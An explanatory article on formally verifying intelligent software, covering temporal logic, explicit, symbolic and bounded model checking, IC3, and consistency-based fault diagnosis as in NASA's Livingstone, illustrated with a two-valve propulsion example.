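# Formal verification of intelligent software: model checking and model-based reasoning in safety-critical systems

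## What is intelligent software, and what does it mean to verify it?

Formal verification uses mathematical methods, usually automated, to establish whether a computer system meets a precisely stated requirement. Intelligent software computes a response to its situation, whereas a conventional program follows a sequence that a programmer specified for each case. Spacecraft controllers, fault-diagnosis systems, aircraft vision systems and production planners can contain intelligent software, and in several of these uses a wrong output can destroy equipment or kill people.

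Model checking takes a formal model of a system and searches all its behaviours for a violation of a requirement. Model-based reasoning runs inside the intelligent system and uses a similar model to infer what has gone wrong and what to do about it. Because the models are so alike, researchers at NASA thought around 2000 that they could use model checking to verify model-based reasoners.

NASA had two practical reasons to care about autonomy software: cost and distance. Pecheur's *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA* cites cost because every spacecraft then in operation had a team of engineers watching it from the ground. Distance matters because a signal can take 20 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars, and none arrives while the spacecraft is behind a planet.

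### Where the behaviour comes from

Intelligent programs differ in the origin of their behaviour, and this decides what there is to check.

Many diagnosers and planners consist of a general reasoning engine and a model of the plant, the physical system that the software controls or diagnoses, such as a propulsion system or a production line. The engine is the same program in every application. The model is declarative, meaning that it states what is true of the plant without specifying what to do in which order. Menzies and Pecheur (2004), in *Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate this with a toy medical example. Its facts link measles to a temperature and spots, and a stomach illness to a temperature and dehydration. An engine can use these facts to infer a disease from symptoms, work backwards from spots to a possible cause, or find the symptom (dehydration)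 that would tell the two illnesses apart. Only a short query changes between these tasks. Livingstone, the NASA diagnosis system that flew in 1999 as part of the Remote Agent spacecraft controller, uses a declarative model of hardware.

Because the engine and the model are separate, they can be checked separately. Pecheur compares the engine to a compiler because its designers verify it once and application developers then trust it, as C programmers trust a C compiler. The model is new for each plant, so that is where a developer's own mistakes will be. Pecheur, Visser and Simmons (2001), in *RIACS Workshop on the Verification and Validation of Autonomous and Adaptive Systems*, report that such systems had not turned out to be correct by design. Some people had hoped they would be, since a sound engine with a true model should give true answers. In practice, people found plant models hard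 to write without mistakes, and engine designers sometimes gave up completeness for speed. Even with a good model, an engine can still miss a fault if the sensors supply too little information.

Hand-written rules are an older approach. A rule has the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this", and a collection of them makes up what was once called an expert system. This approach also uses an engine, but a rule records an expert's conclusion and need not describe how the plant works. Tools can search a rule base for structural anomalies: a combination of inputs that no rule handles, a rule whose conditions repeat another's, or a circle of rules that depend on one another. Many of these anomalies are harmless. In figures that Menzies and Pecheur reproduce from real expert systems, 33 of 75 reports of missing rules were true errors, as were 20 of 24 reports of circularity, but only 14 of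 73 reports of repeated conditions. It seems more serious for safety that a rule base with no anomalies can still give wrong advice, because these checks don't compare the rules with the plant.

A learned component gets its behaviour from training data. It is usually a neural network, which is a large numerical function. Training adjusts the function's parameters until its outputs fit the examples. The large language models behind chatbots and coding agents are also learned components. A reviewer who inspects a learned component finds only numbers, with no facts or rules to read. Pecheur and colleagues also note that adaptive systems are mainly used where no good model of the plant exists, which leaves a verifier unsure what to verify against.

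One product can contain all of these. A planner with an explicit model may depend on a neural network for information about its surroundings, and hand-written rules may limit what either can command. When somebody claims to have verified "the system", readers therefore need to check which part was verified.

### Why scenario testing falls short

Engineers usually check software by scenario testing. They connect the program to a test harness, which feeds it a prepared series of inputs and compares each output with the expected one. This works fairly well for a conventional spacecraft, because its operators send explicit commands and a tester can send the same ones. If something odd happens in flight, experts on the ground choose the response. In the slides *Verification of Intelligent Software*, Pecheur (2003) contrasts this with testing an autonomous spacecraft. The tester of a conventional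 controller works with messages such as "Open valve 2" and "Valve 1 stuck", while the tester of an autonomous one sends "Go to Saturn" and receives "Here we are". Between those two messages, the software on board makes nearly all the decisions that need checking, and there is no convenient place to attach a harness to test them.

The greater difficulty is the number of situations. Engineers build autonomous software to handle situations that nobody listed in advance, but a test suite covers only the situations someone has listed. Each test also needs an expected output, so somebody must already have worked out the right response. Adding tests cannot keep up with the number of possible situations. Twenty components that can each be working or broken give about a million combinations (2 to the power 20), without counting the order of the failures, the commands in between, or what the software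 has stored from earlier events.

Parallel processes make testing harder still, because the same inputs can lead to different executions. Two independent processes that take *n* steps each can interleave in (2*n*)!/(*n*!)² orders, or 184,756 orders for ten steps each. The operating system's scheduler picks one of these orders on each run, so a passing test covers only one order, and the next run of the same test may follow another.

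Menzies and Pecheur add that it is very hard to assess how much of this space a test suite has covered, so nobody can say how much risk remains. This seems to be the most damaging point for a safety case, because engineers could tolerate a small sample if they knew what it represented.

Testing is still necessary because tests run the real program, whereas a model checker usually works on a simplified model and misses whatever the simplification removed. Pecheur treats the methods as complementary, with model checking for timing errors between parallel parts and testing for later issues such as whether interfaces fit together.

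### A plant with two valves

Checking all behaviours first requires a description of them. In *Formal Verification of Diagnosability via Symbolic Model Checking*, Cimatti, Pecheur and Cavada (2003) use a simplified segment of the main propulsion system of the X-34, an experimental NASA space vehicle, as a small example.

A pneumatic valve (PV) controls the flow in a line that feeds the engine. A spring holds PV closed. When an electrically controlled solenoid valve (SV) opens, it admits gas that pushes PV open against the spring. When SV closes, the spring can close PV again. Either valve can stick permanently in its current position at any time. SV has no sensor. PV has two position switches, one for "open" and one for "closed", and these can also fail.

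A state is a complete description of the plant at one moment. It gives each valve's position (open or closed) and condition (ok or stuck), which makes sixteen combinations for the two valves. If each switch can also be either working or broken, there are sixty-four, which is more than most people would want to check by hand even in this small example.

A transition system is a model made of states, initial states and the allowed steps between states. If both valves are closed and healthy and the controller commands SV to open, the allowed steps can end with both valves open, or SV can stick first so that nothing moves. The model must include both possibilities, because a diagnosis system is meant to identify failures like the second. Cimatti and colleagues write a plant model as ⟨*X*, *U*, *Y*, *δ*, *λ*⟩, where *X*, *U* and *Y* are finite sets of states, inputs (commands) and outputs (sensor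 readings). The transition relation *δ* ⊆ *X* × *U* × *X* contains a triple (*x*, *u*, *x*′) whenever the plant can go from state *x* to state *x*′ on command *u*. The observation relation *λ* ⊆ *X* × *Y* pairs each state with the readings it can produce. One state may have several possible readings, so the modeller can represent an unreliable sensor. The initial states are specified separately, as an assumption about what is known at the start.

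The controller and the diagnosis system have access only to the commands and the readings, not to the state itself. If the controller commands SV to open and the switches do not show PV open, SV or PV may have stuck, or both switches may have failed. If PV sticks while SV is idle, nothing reveals it until someone operates SV.

A property is a precise statement about behaviour that a model or component must satisfy. "As long as nothing is stuck, a command to open SV leads to an open PV" is nearly precise enough. An engineer must still decide whether "leads to" means at the next step or eventually, and what should happen if a command to close arrives first. Almost any requirement in ordinary language raises similar questions, and people often find mistakes while answering them, before running any tool.

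Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, or "does things right" in Pecheur's words, and validation checks whether it meets the real need, or "does the right things". He adds that the boundary depends on what one takes to be the specification. Suppose the real PV can leak, but the model of the two valves doesn't include leaks. A model checker may correctly confirm every specified property of the model, and the system may still fail because nobody validated the model against the hardware. Cimatti and colleagues state that they leave aside how well the model matches the plant. This is reasonable for a paper on method, but every result of this kind applies to the plant only if the model matches it.

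A fault is a physical failure of the plant, such as a stuck PV. An error is wrong behaviour of the software, such as a diagnosis that blames SV when PV has stuck. Usage varies in the literature. Pecheur and Cimatti (2002), in *Formal Verification of Diagnosability via Symbolic Model Checking*, use "fault" for a deflated tyre and "failure" for the car crash that may follow. The distinction between fault and error matters when adding back-ups. Hardware breaks down more or less at random, through wear or damage, so a spare unit helps. Programs fail almost entirely because of design mistakes, which an identical back-up program also contains. Menzies and Pecheur mention the Space Shuttle's on-board computers as an exception, because they ran software of different designs.

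### How the question arose

In December 2000, NASA engineers and verification researchers met at Asilomar, California, for the workshop that Pecheur and colleagues describe. Of the 42 people invited, 28 came from verification and 14 from autonomous and adaptive systems. The two groups did not yet have much common ground. Only two of the sixteen participants in the session on complex systems were NASA autonomy researchers, and the session turned into a debate about whether formal methods were worth the effort.

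A larger meeting followed within four months. "Model-Based Validation of Intelligence" was one of seven symposia that AAAI, the main American society for AI research, held at Stanford on 26 to 28 March 2001 (Atkins, Khatib and colleagues, 2001, *AAAI 2001 Spring Symposium series reports*). Lina Khatib and Charles Pecheur, both at NASA Ames Research Center, chaired it. The organisers included Edmund Clarke, one of the inventors of model checking, and Nicola Muscettola, who worked on the Remote Agent. The call for papers, *Model-Based Validation of Intelligence* (AAAI, 2000), covered both verification techniques in AI systems and AI techniques in verification systems. Its other topics included the verification of "domain models and reasoning engine code", formal semantics for AI systems, adaptive systems, and "validation criteria and coverage measurements".

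The papers dealt mostly with software that has explicit models or rules. AAAI's published list, *Model-Based Validation of Intelligence*, has nineteen titles, on subjects ranging from planning and rule bases to a propellant plant for Mars. One title includes the word "coverage". No title mentions neural networks or learning.

The questions the organisers posed in 2001 still apply to diagnosers and planners, mostly unchanged. An engineer must ask whether the plant model is right and whether the sensors can tell one fault from another. Learned components have changed several of the other questions.

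Discussing domain models and engine code assumes that a system has both and that a person can read the model. In a neural network, the engine is a small set of arithmetic operations, and everything specific to the task is in the trained parameters. Checking whether the model describes the plant correctly then means checking whether the training and test examples represent the conditions of use, and where the gaps are. The Asilomar participants had already called this a big problem, and for learned systems they could recommend little beyond black-box testing and statistics.

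Specification has become harder too. Writing down what PV should do when SV opens takes a few minutes. For a network that finds runways in camera images, the requirement is about runways but the input is pixels, and no formula connects the two. Researchers have since learned to prove narrower properties of networks, but someone still has to argue that the narrow property is the one that matters. Code coverage is also a very poor measure of what the tests have checked, because a single image can exercise almost every line of the program that evaluates a network.

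Pecheur's 2003 slides list learning in adaptive systems among the open problems and separate verification "after training" from verification "including training". Most networks pose the first problem, because their parameters stay fixed in service. The Asilomar group thought the second much harder and could not even settle what to require. A controller that is adapting to a hardware failure might be unsafe for a short time, and the group wondered whether returning to safety within a fixed number of seconds would be good enough. They also observed that learned systems often have no good way to detect when they are outside their range of expertise. One suggestion was to put a wrapper around the network to keep it from operating there. This wrapper is an early form of the runtime guard, a simpler, verified component that checks or overrides the output of an unverified one during operation.

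## How does a model checker examine every behaviour of a model?

A model checker takes a transition system and a property, and returns "true" if every behaviour of the system satisfies the property. Otherwise it returns "false", normally with a counterexample, a sequence of states that violates the property. An exhaustive search of a finite model can finish, even though a behaviour can go on forever, because the model has only finitely many states.

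*A Symbolic Model Checking Framework for Safety Analysis, Diagnosis, and Synthesis* (Bertoli, Bozzano and Cimatti) defines a transition system as ⟨*S*, *S*₀, *I*, *R*⟩, where *S* is the set of states, *S*₀ the initial states, *I* the inputs and *R* ⊆ *S* × *I* × *S* the allowed steps. Every state must have at least one successor. A path starts in an initial state and follows *R* from state to state.

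The two X-34 valves make a model small enough to follow by hand. Together with PV's switches, they have 64 hidden states, which the controller cannot observe directly. The controller's current command can be "open SV", "close SV" or nothing, so the model has 192 states in total.

A simple set of rules for one step could be:

1. Any healthy valve may stick where it is, and any working switch may break. Neither ever recovers.
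2. SV moves to the commanded position unless it is stuck.
3. PV takes SV's position unless PV is stuck.
4. The controller issues any of the three commands for the next step.

At the start both valves are closed and nothing is faulty.

### Writing properties in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a formal language for properties over time. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes single paths, with operators such as G ("always"), F ("eventually") and X ("at the next step"). Computation tree logic (CTL) describes the tree of possible futures that branches from each state, so it puts A ("on all paths") or E ("on at least one path") before each operator.

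| Formula | Logic | Read aloud |
|---|---|---|
| AG (command = open → AX PV = open) | CTL | Whenever the command is "open", PV is open after the next step, whatever happens. |
| G (command = open → F PV = open) | LTL | Whenever the command is "open", PV is open then or at some later time. |
| AG EF (PV = closed) | CTL | From every reachable state, there is some way to get PV closed. |
| F G (PV = closed) | LTL | From some moment on, PV stays closed for good. |

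Each logic can express properties that the other cannot. LTL cannot express "there is some way to get PV closed", because that is a statement about alternative paths, not a single path. CTL has no exact equivalent of the last formula.

The requirement "as long as nothing is stuck, a command to open SV leads to an open PV" can now have a definite meaning. If "leads to" means "at the next step", and *ok* means that neither valve is stuck, the CTL formula is

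AG (command = open → AX (*ok* → PV = open)).

A model checker returns "true" for it. If neither valve is stuck after the step, neither became stuck during it, so SV opened and PV followed.

Without the condition *ok*, the formula is the one at the top of the table, and the answer is "false". One counterexample has two states:

| | Command | SV | PV |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 0 | open | closed, healthy | closed, healthy |
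| State 1 | any | closed, stuck | closed, healthy |

SV stuck before it could move, so no gas reached PV. A different tool might report the case in which PV sticks, since one violation is enough to show that the property fails. The property still fails with "eventually" in place of "at the next step", because SV stays stuck, PV stays closed, and state 1 can repeat forever. Such a counterexample is an infinite path, and a finite model that has one always has one made up of a finite beginning followed by a loop.

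A counterexample is often more useful to an engineer than the yes-or-no answer. Holzmann's *The Model Checker SPIN* (1997) describes operating-system code in which a client process could go to sleep and never wake. Somebody had found the flaw and proposed a fix. Holzmann modelled the code in no more than 300 reachable states, and SPIN, the model checker he developed at Bell Labs, showed within seconds that the process could still sleep forever with the fix in place. The trace led him to the actual cause, which was that the client, after waking, checked for the resource again without first reclaiming the lock. Engineers also write properties they expect to be false. In the slides *Software Model Checking Tools and Trends at NASA* by Havelund, Pecheur and colleagues (2000), one specification is that a program never enters its critical section, and the three-state counterexample shows how it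 does.

### Explicit search

SPIN handles one state at a time. It keeps a table of the states it has visited, which at first holds only the initial states. It takes a state, generates all its successors, checks them, and adds any that are not yet in the table, so it never explores the same state twice. SPIN searches depth-first, following one path as far as it leads before backing up, so when it reaches a violation, the current path is the counterexample. If it runs out of new states without finding a violation, the property holds.

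For the two valves, this search visits 48 of the 64 hidden states, or 144 of 192 when commands are included. No sequence of steps leads to the other 16 hidden states, in which PV is healthy but in a different position from SV.

Properties with "eventually" need more work, because no single state violates them. SPIN negates the LTL formula and converts it into a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that accepts an infinite path if the path takes it through a marked state infinitely often. It then runs the machine in step with the model. A violation exists exactly when some marked state is reachable from the start and also from itself. One depth-first search finds the reachable marked states, and a nested search from each checks for a path back to that state. The nested searches at most double the running time and need almost no extra memory.

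Memory is usually the limit. When the full table does not fit, SPIN can record each state by setting two bits at addresses computed from the state's contents. In one of Holzmann's examples, a protocol with about 427,000 states, this method reached nearly all of them with 1 percent of the memory of a full search. But SPIN may skip a state if its bits are the same as another's, so a search that finds no errors is a strong test, not a proof.

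### Symbolic search

SMV, a model checker that Ken McMillan developed at Carnegie Mellon University, works on whole sets of states. A short formula can describe a very large set. For example, "PV is open" describes 32 of the 64 hidden states in the valve model, and the formula would be just as short if the model had a million hidden states.

To find everything reachable, a symbolic model checker can start with the initial states and repeatedly add all their successors:

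*Z*₀ = *S*₀

*Z*ₙ₊₁ = *Z*ₙ ∪ {*s*′ : (*s*, *i*, *s*′) ∈ *R* for some *s* ∈ *Z*ₙ and *i* ∈ *I*}

When *Z*ₙ₊₁ = *Z*ₙ, the set has reached a fixed point and contains every reachable state. In the valve model, the set grows from 1 hidden state to 24, then 44, then 48, and a fourth round adds nothing. The last four states added have SV stuck closed and PV stuck open, one for each combination of switch faults. They take three steps to reach because both valves must open, then SV must close while PV sticks, and then SV must stick.

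SMV stores each set of states as a binary decision diagram (BDD), a graph that tests variables one at a time in a fixed order, with repeated parts merged. The tests lead to 1 for states in the set and 0 for the rest. For a given order, each set has exactly one diagram, so checking whether two sets are equal takes almost no time.

The order of the variables can determine whether the method works at all. For example, a diagram might represent the condition that the two valves in each of twenty pairs, an SV and a PV, have the same position. If the diagram tests each SV followed directly by its PV, it needs 62 nodes. If it tests all twenty SVs and then all twenty PVs, it needs 3,145,727, because it has to keep track of every SV position until it tests the matching PV. Finding the best order is itself very hard. In *Practical Formal Verification of Diagnosability of Large Models via Symbolic Model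 Checking* by Cavada and Pecheur (2003), building the BDDs for a model of a propellant plant took 1,016 seconds without reordering and 14 seconds with a good order, though finding a good order took about 15 minutes.

Symbolic model checking can handle models far too large to store in an explicit table. Pecheur's *Verification of Intelligent Control Software* reports that SMV took less than a minute to check a 10¹⁷-state model of a plant that would make rocket propellant from the Martian atmosphere. An enhanced version handled a later model of about 10⁵⁵ states in minutes. Every state in these models was reachable in at most three transitions, so SMV got to the fixed point quickly. A model with far fewer states can be harder to check if it needs thousands of rounds.

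### Bounded search and induction

Bounded model checking asks a smaller question: does a counterexample of at most *k* steps exist? The tool makes a separate copy of the state variables for each moment and joins the copies into one formula:

*S*₀(*x*₀) ∧ *R*(*x*₀, *i*₁, *x*₁) ∧ … ∧ *R*(*x*ₖ₋₁, *i*ₖ, *x*ₖ) ∧ "the property fails on *x*₀, …, *x*ₖ"

Here *S*₀(*x*₀) means that *x*₀ is an initial state, and *R*(*x*₀, *i*₁, *x*₁) means that input *i*₁ can take the plant from *x*₀ to *x*₁. A satisfiability (SAT) solver searches for values that make such a formula true. Any values it finds are the counterexample. For the claim that an "open" command always opens PV, *k* = 1 is enough to find the stuck SV. If the solver proves that no such values exist, the tool increases *k* and tries again.

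Cavada and Pecheur compared bounded model checking with BDDs on NASA's model of the X-34 propulsion system. NuSMV, a rewritten version of SMV, had not finished building the BDDs after 24 hours, while its bounded checker prepared the same model in 3 seconds. Another version of SMV, which automatically removes redundant variables, built the BDDs in 10 seconds but ran out of memory on a model with two linked copies of the plant. The bounded checker handled that model in seconds too. Cavada and Pecheur attribute the bounded checker's success partly to the kind of model and warn that it might not carry over to other models.

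A bounded search that finds no violation rules out violations only within the first *k* steps. If engineers know that every reachable state lies within three steps of the start, as in the valve model, a search to depth three is enough to check any property of single states. Usually they don't know such a limit, so they need induction.

Induction uses two SAT checks. The base check confirms that the property holds in every initial state. The step check looks for a state that satisfies the property and has a successor that violates it. If the base check passes and the step check finds no such state, the property holds however long the system runs.

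Suppose the controller never commands SV to open. PV then stays closed, but plain induction fails to prove it. The step check finds a state in which SV is open and PV is closed and healthy, and one step later the gas pushes PV open. The plant can never reach that state, but the step check starts from every state that satisfies the property. One remedy is to prove a stronger property, "both valves are closed", which rules out the unreachable state and passes both checks. Another is to require the property to hold for two consecutive states before the violation. The unreachable state cannot be the second of these, because a healthy PV has the same position as SV after every step. The base check must then cover the first two states of every path.

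IC3, which Aaron Bradley published in 2011, finds such strengthenings automatically. As *IC3-Evolve* (2026) outlines, the algorithm keeps a series of formulas, called frames, *F*₀, *F*₁, *F*₂, …. Each *F*ᵢ describes a set that includes every state reachable in at most *i* steps, and possibly others. IC3 looks for a state in the latest frame that can step to a violation, then tries to show that the earlier frames cannot lead to that state. If the chain of predecessors goes back to an initial state, it is a counterexample. Otherwise, IC3 adds a condition that excludes the state and, if possible, many similar ones. In the valve example, the state with SV open could lead IC3 to add the condition "SV is closed". When two neighbouring frames become equal, they describe a set that the system cannot leave and that contains no violation, so the property holds. Each query covers only one step, so IC3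 avoids the long formulas of bounded model checking.

### State explosion

In state explosion, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables or parallel parts. Twenty independent copies of the valve pair together have 64²⁰ hidden states, about 10³⁶.

The standard algorithm for checking CTL works through the formula from the inside outwards. For AG (command = open → AX PV = open), it marks the states where PV is open, then the states from which every next step leads to a marked one, and so on. Each part of the formula needs one pass over the model, so the time is proportional to |*φ*| × (|*S*| + |*R*|), where |*φ*| is the number of parts in the formula, |*S*| the number of states and |*R*| the number of transitions. The time is linear in the size of the model, but that size grows exponentially with the number of variables. For LTL, the time can also grow exponentially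 with the number of temporal operators. Holzmann considers this a minor problem because useful formulas rarely have more than two or three.

Partial-order reduction skips interleavings that make no difference. If two processes take ten steps each, the steps don't affect each other, and the property doesn't depend on their order, a model checker can examine just one of the 184,756 possible orders, visiting 21 states instead of 121. Real processes interact, so the savings vary. Holzmann gives a typical saving of 10 to 90 percent in memory and time. In his best case, a leader election algorithm, the reduction turned exponential growth into linear growth.

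Abstraction replaces the model with a coarser one. In an example from Havelund and colleagues, a program has two integers, *x* and *y*, and only whether they are equal matters, so a single yes-or-no variable can replace both. When the program adds 1 to *y*, "equal" becomes "not equal", but "not equal" could stay the same or become "equal", so the abstract model allows both. It therefore has every behaviour of the original and perhaps some extra ones. If a property holds on every path of the abstract model, it also holds on every path of the original. A counterexample may be spurious, so a person or another tool must check whether the original program can follow it. If a model instead leaves out some of the original's behaviours, any counterexample is real, but a result of "true" covers only the behaviours that remain.

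Even with these methods, current tools leave many problems unsolved. In the *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025* (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, 2025), the winning tool, rIC3, solved 274 of 330 safety problems on digital circuits, with an hour and 16 processor cores for each. The organisers had removed problems that every entrant could solve within ten seconds, so the success rate on everyday work should be higher. The *Model Checking Contest, Results for 2026* (Kordon, Dal Zilio and colleagues, 2026) covers models of parallel processes and includes CTL and LTL questions. Together, all the tools in that contest computed 79 percent of the requested values.

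Some researchers now use large language models to help with the search. *CIll* (2026) uses them to generate the strengthened properties needed for induction. This seems a fairly safe use of an unreliable tool, because a wrong suggestion fails the base or step check and wastes only time.

### What a "true" answer leaves open

The model checker may itself contain an error. A counterexample is easy to check by replaying it, but for years model checkers gave no evidence for a "true" answer that anyone else could examine. Since 2024 the hardware competition has required a certificate for each such answer in its main circuit track. *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* (Froleyks, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the certificate as a second circuit with a property that a separate program can confirm by induction. Checking all the results of the 2024 winner, including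 counterexamples, added 34 percent to its running time. Preiner and colleagues report that the certificate checker rejected 9 of 992 certificates in 2025. An answer whose certificate is rejected may still be correct, but nobody should rely on it yet.

A certificate covers only the model, not the plant, so it doesn't protect against modelling mistakes, which happen even in routine details. Holzmann's model of a textbook communication protocol accepted a repeated message as new because of how the model counted sequence numbers, not because of a flaw in the protocol. He noticed the mistake because a simulation visibly went wrong. A mistake that removes bad behaviour from the model is much harder to notice, because the checker then reports that the properties hold.

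The property may also be the wrong one, or it may hold vacuously, for instance because contradictory constraints have left the model with no initial state. The valve model satisfies the formula "after a command to open, PV is open unless a valve is stuck", but so would a plant in which PV never closes. An engineer who wants PV to stay closed until someone commands it to open has to write a separate property for that.

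## How does a model-based diagnosis system infer a fault?

A model-based diagnosis system compares sensor readings with the predictions of its plant model. When the two disagree, it looks for component faults that would account for the readings. Two papers established the usual method, consistency-based diagnosis. *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) defined it in logic. *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) described a working program for electronic circuits, the General Diagnostic Engine (GDE).

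### From a contradiction to a list of suspects

In the two-valve plant, PV should open when SV does, and PV's open and closed switches should indicate its position. Suppose both valves start closed and healthy, and the controller commands SV to open. One step later, the open switch is off and the closed switch is on, so both show that PV is closed.

The diagnosis system first assumes that all four components work. If they do, SV opens on command, PV follows it, and the open switch then turns on. But the open switch is off, so SV, PV and the open switch cannot all be working. A set of components that cannot all be working, given the observations, is called a conflict. The same reasoning about the closed switch gives a second conflict, {SV, PV, closed switch}.

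An explanation must include at least one component from every conflict, and a set that does so is called a hitting set. The minimal hitting sets, from which no component can be removed, are {SV}, {PV} and {open switch, closed switch} here. One broken switch is not enough, because the other switch's reading would still contradict the assumption that both valves are healthy.

Reiter's definition uses a system description SD, a set COMPONENTS and a set of observations OBS. AB(*c*) means that component *c* is abnormal. A diagnosis is a minimal set Δ ⊆ COMPONENTS for which

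SD ∪ OBS ∪ {AB(*c*) : *c* ∈ Δ} ∪ {¬AB(*c*) : *c* ∈ COMPONENTS − Δ}

is consistent. A set *C* is a conflict if SD ∪ OBS ∪ {¬AB(*c*) : *c* ∈ *C*} is inconsistent. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts. Part of the proof is easy to see: if Δ missed some conflict entirely, all the components in that conflict would count as healthy, and the contradiction would return. Minimality matters because blaming every component would nearly always explain the readings and help nobody.

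A reading that agrees with the prediction can also produce a conflict. De Kleer and Williams use a circuit in which three multipliers, M1, M2 and M3, should each output 6. Adder A1 adds the outputs of M1 and M2, and adder A2 adds those of M2 and M3, so both sums should be 12. A1 gives 10, so {A1, M1, M2} is a conflict. A2 gives 12, as predicted. But if A1 and M1 are working, M2 must have produced 4, and A2 would give 10 if it and M3 were also working. {A1, A2, M1, M3} is therefore also a conflict, and a fault in M2 alone cannot explain both readings. The minimal explanations are {A1}, {M1}, {M2, M3} and {M2, A2}.

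Reiter's algorithm finds hitting sets by growing a tree. It starts from any conflict and makes one branch for each component in it. On each branch, it uses a theorem prover to look for a conflict that contains none of the components chosen so far, and branches on it. If there is no such conflict, the components on the branch form a diagnosis. The algorithm drops any branch that contains a diagnosis it has already found. It computes conflicts only as needed to grow the tree, because every call to the theorem prover takes a lot of computation. Five calls are enough for the two valves.

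### Weighing the candidates

Three explanations are too many for a controller that has to act, so most systems also use probabilities. In this context an explanation is called a candidate: an assignment of modes to components that is consistent with the commands and observations so far. A mode is the condition of one component, such as open, closed or stuck open. De Kleer and Williams assume that components fail independently, so the initial probability of a candidate that blames the set *C* is

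∏ *p*(*c*) for *c* in *C* × ∏ (1 − *p*(*c*)) for *c* not in *C*.

Suppose, for illustration, that each valve has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stuck and each switch a 1 in 100 chance of being broken. The factors for healthy components are close to 1 and make little difference. A diagnosis of one stuck valve then has a weight of about 1/1,000, and a diagnosis of two broken switches has a weight of about 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000. The weights of the two valve diagnoses and the switch diagnosis are in the ratio 10 : 10 : 1, so their probabilities are about 48, 48 and 5 percent after rounding.

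This calculation assumes that two broken switches would certainly give the observed readings. When a candidate doesn't predict a value, GDE instead treats all possible values as equally likely. Two broken switches could then give four different pairs of readings, which cuts that candidate's weight to a quarter and its share to about 1 percent.

Assuming that faults are independent is riskier. If both switches share a connector that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the switch explanation becomes about as likely as a fault in either valve. De Kleer and Williams acknowledge that their approach could include dependent faults, but only with much more data.

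GDE also recommends what to measure next. It uses the entropy of the candidates' probabilities, *H* = −∑ *p* log *p*, which is high when many candidates are about equally likely and zero when only one is left. For each possible measurement, GDE calculates the expected entropy after it and chooses the measurement with the lowest value. It looks only one measurement ahead, because planning a whole sequence would take too long.

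With the weights 10 : 10 : 1, the entropy is 1.23 bits. Looking at PV directly would reduce it to 0.95 bits on average, since PV would most likely be closed and either valve could still be faulty. Measuring the gas pressure between the valves would reduce it to 0.23 bits, because the pressure shows whether SV opened.

A technician with a pressure gauge can follow this advice, but a spacecraft has only the sensors it was launched with, and their number is limited because each adds weight. Several candidates therefore often remain. *How should I compute my candidates?* (2022) describes a substantial number of competing diagnoses as common in systems generally. Diagnosability is the question of whether the available commands and sensors can separate the candidates that matter.

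### How Livingstone reasons

*A Model-based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems* (Williams and Nayak, 1996) describes how NASA's Livingstone applies these ideas in a controller that must respond quickly. Its models use qualitative variables, which have a few possible values instead of exact numbers. For example, in the valve model in Pecheur and Simmons's *From Livingstone to SMV*, flow can be off, low, nominal or high. Using so few values makes the reasoning faster and prevents false alarms when the real flow differs slightly from the designer's estimate. However, a small leak can go unnoticed as long as the flow still counts as nominal.

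Each component has nominal modes and fault modes. The example valve can be open, closed, stuck open or stuck closed, and each mode imposes constraints, such as no flow through a closed valve. Commands move the valve between its nominal modes, while a fault can occur at any step without a command. A command can repair some faults. The electronic driver that operates a valve has a "resettable" failure mode, and a reset command returns it to normal.

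GDE had no fault modes. It needed only a model of correct behaviour, which helps when nobody knows all the ways a part can fail, but it allowed a "broken" valve to do anything. Fault modes rule out physically absurd explanations and let the controller predict what a broken part will do next. They also remove a useful shortcut, because adding another broken component to a candidate no longer always gives another candidate, as it does in GDE. In the two-valve plant, "SV stuck closed" explains the readings, but "SV stuck closed and PV stuck open" doesn't, because working switches would show PV open.

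A modeller can still allow for unforeseen faults by adding an "unknown" mode with no constraints. This mode is consistent with any reading, so it needs a low probability to keep it from displacing more specific explanations.

Livingstone has two main functions. Mode identification works out which modes the components are in. Mode recovery, which Williams and Nayak call mode reconfiguration, chooses commands that will bring the plant to the controller's target configuration.

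For mode identification, Livingstone assigns each component either its nominal transition or one of its fault transitions, and looks for the most probable combination that fits the readings. The method is conflict-directed best-first search. Livingstone keeps a list of combinations in order of probability and tests the first one. If the test finds a contradiction, it also returns a conflict, and from then on Livingstone extends that combination only in ways that change something in the conflict. On the two-valve plant, the search could go like this:

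| Assumed faulty | Probability before the readings | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 1 | Contradiction; conflict {SV, PV, open switch} |
| Open switch | about 1/100 | Contradiction; conflict {SV, PV, closed switch} |
| SV stuck closed | about 1/1,000 | Consistent |
| PV stuck closed | about 1/1,000 | Consistent |
| Both switches | about 1/10,000 | Consistent |

A broken switch is more likely than a stuck valve, but Livingstone never tests a change to the closed switch alone because that would not resolve the first conflict.

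On larger models, the search skips nearly all the possible combinations of modes. Williams and Nayak tested Livingstone on a simulated spacecraft called Newmaap, a scaled-down version of the Saturn probe Cassini. The model had 80 components with an average of 3.5 modes each, which allows up to about 3 × 10⁴³ combinations. In seven failure scenarios, mode identification tested 4 to 16 combinations and took 1.5 to 5.5 seconds on a workstation of the time. Two or three explanations remained in every scenario, mainly because the spacecraft had few sensors.

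They also ran it on ten standard digital circuits, the largest with 3,512 components, and the average number of combinations tested never exceeded 140. But each circuit had only one random fault, which suits a search that tries likely explanations first, so the results are weaker evidence of how it handles several faults at once.

Livingstone can use coarse probabilities. Lindsey and Pecheur explain in *Simulation-Based Verification of Autonomous Controllers via Livingstone PathFinder* that each fault mode has a rank, which estimates the order of magnitude of its probability, so rank 4 means 10⁻⁴. Multiplying powers of ten means adding their exponents, so a candidate's rank is the sum of the ranks of its faults. In the example, each valve fault has rank 3 and each switch fault has rank 2, so the candidates SV and PV have rank 3, and the two switches together have rank 4. Engineers rarely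 know fault probabilities more precisely than this, particularly for a spacecraft built only once.

Mode recovery uses the same search to find the set of commands that reaches the goal in the next step with the lowest total penalty. Cassini had two main engines, and Williams and Nayak describe what should happen if the left one overheats. The controller fires two pyro valves, which are explosive and can change position only once, and opens the remaining ordinary valves that lead to the right engine. Firing any other pyro valves would waste parts that the spacecraft might need later, so the model assigns a high penalty to each firing.

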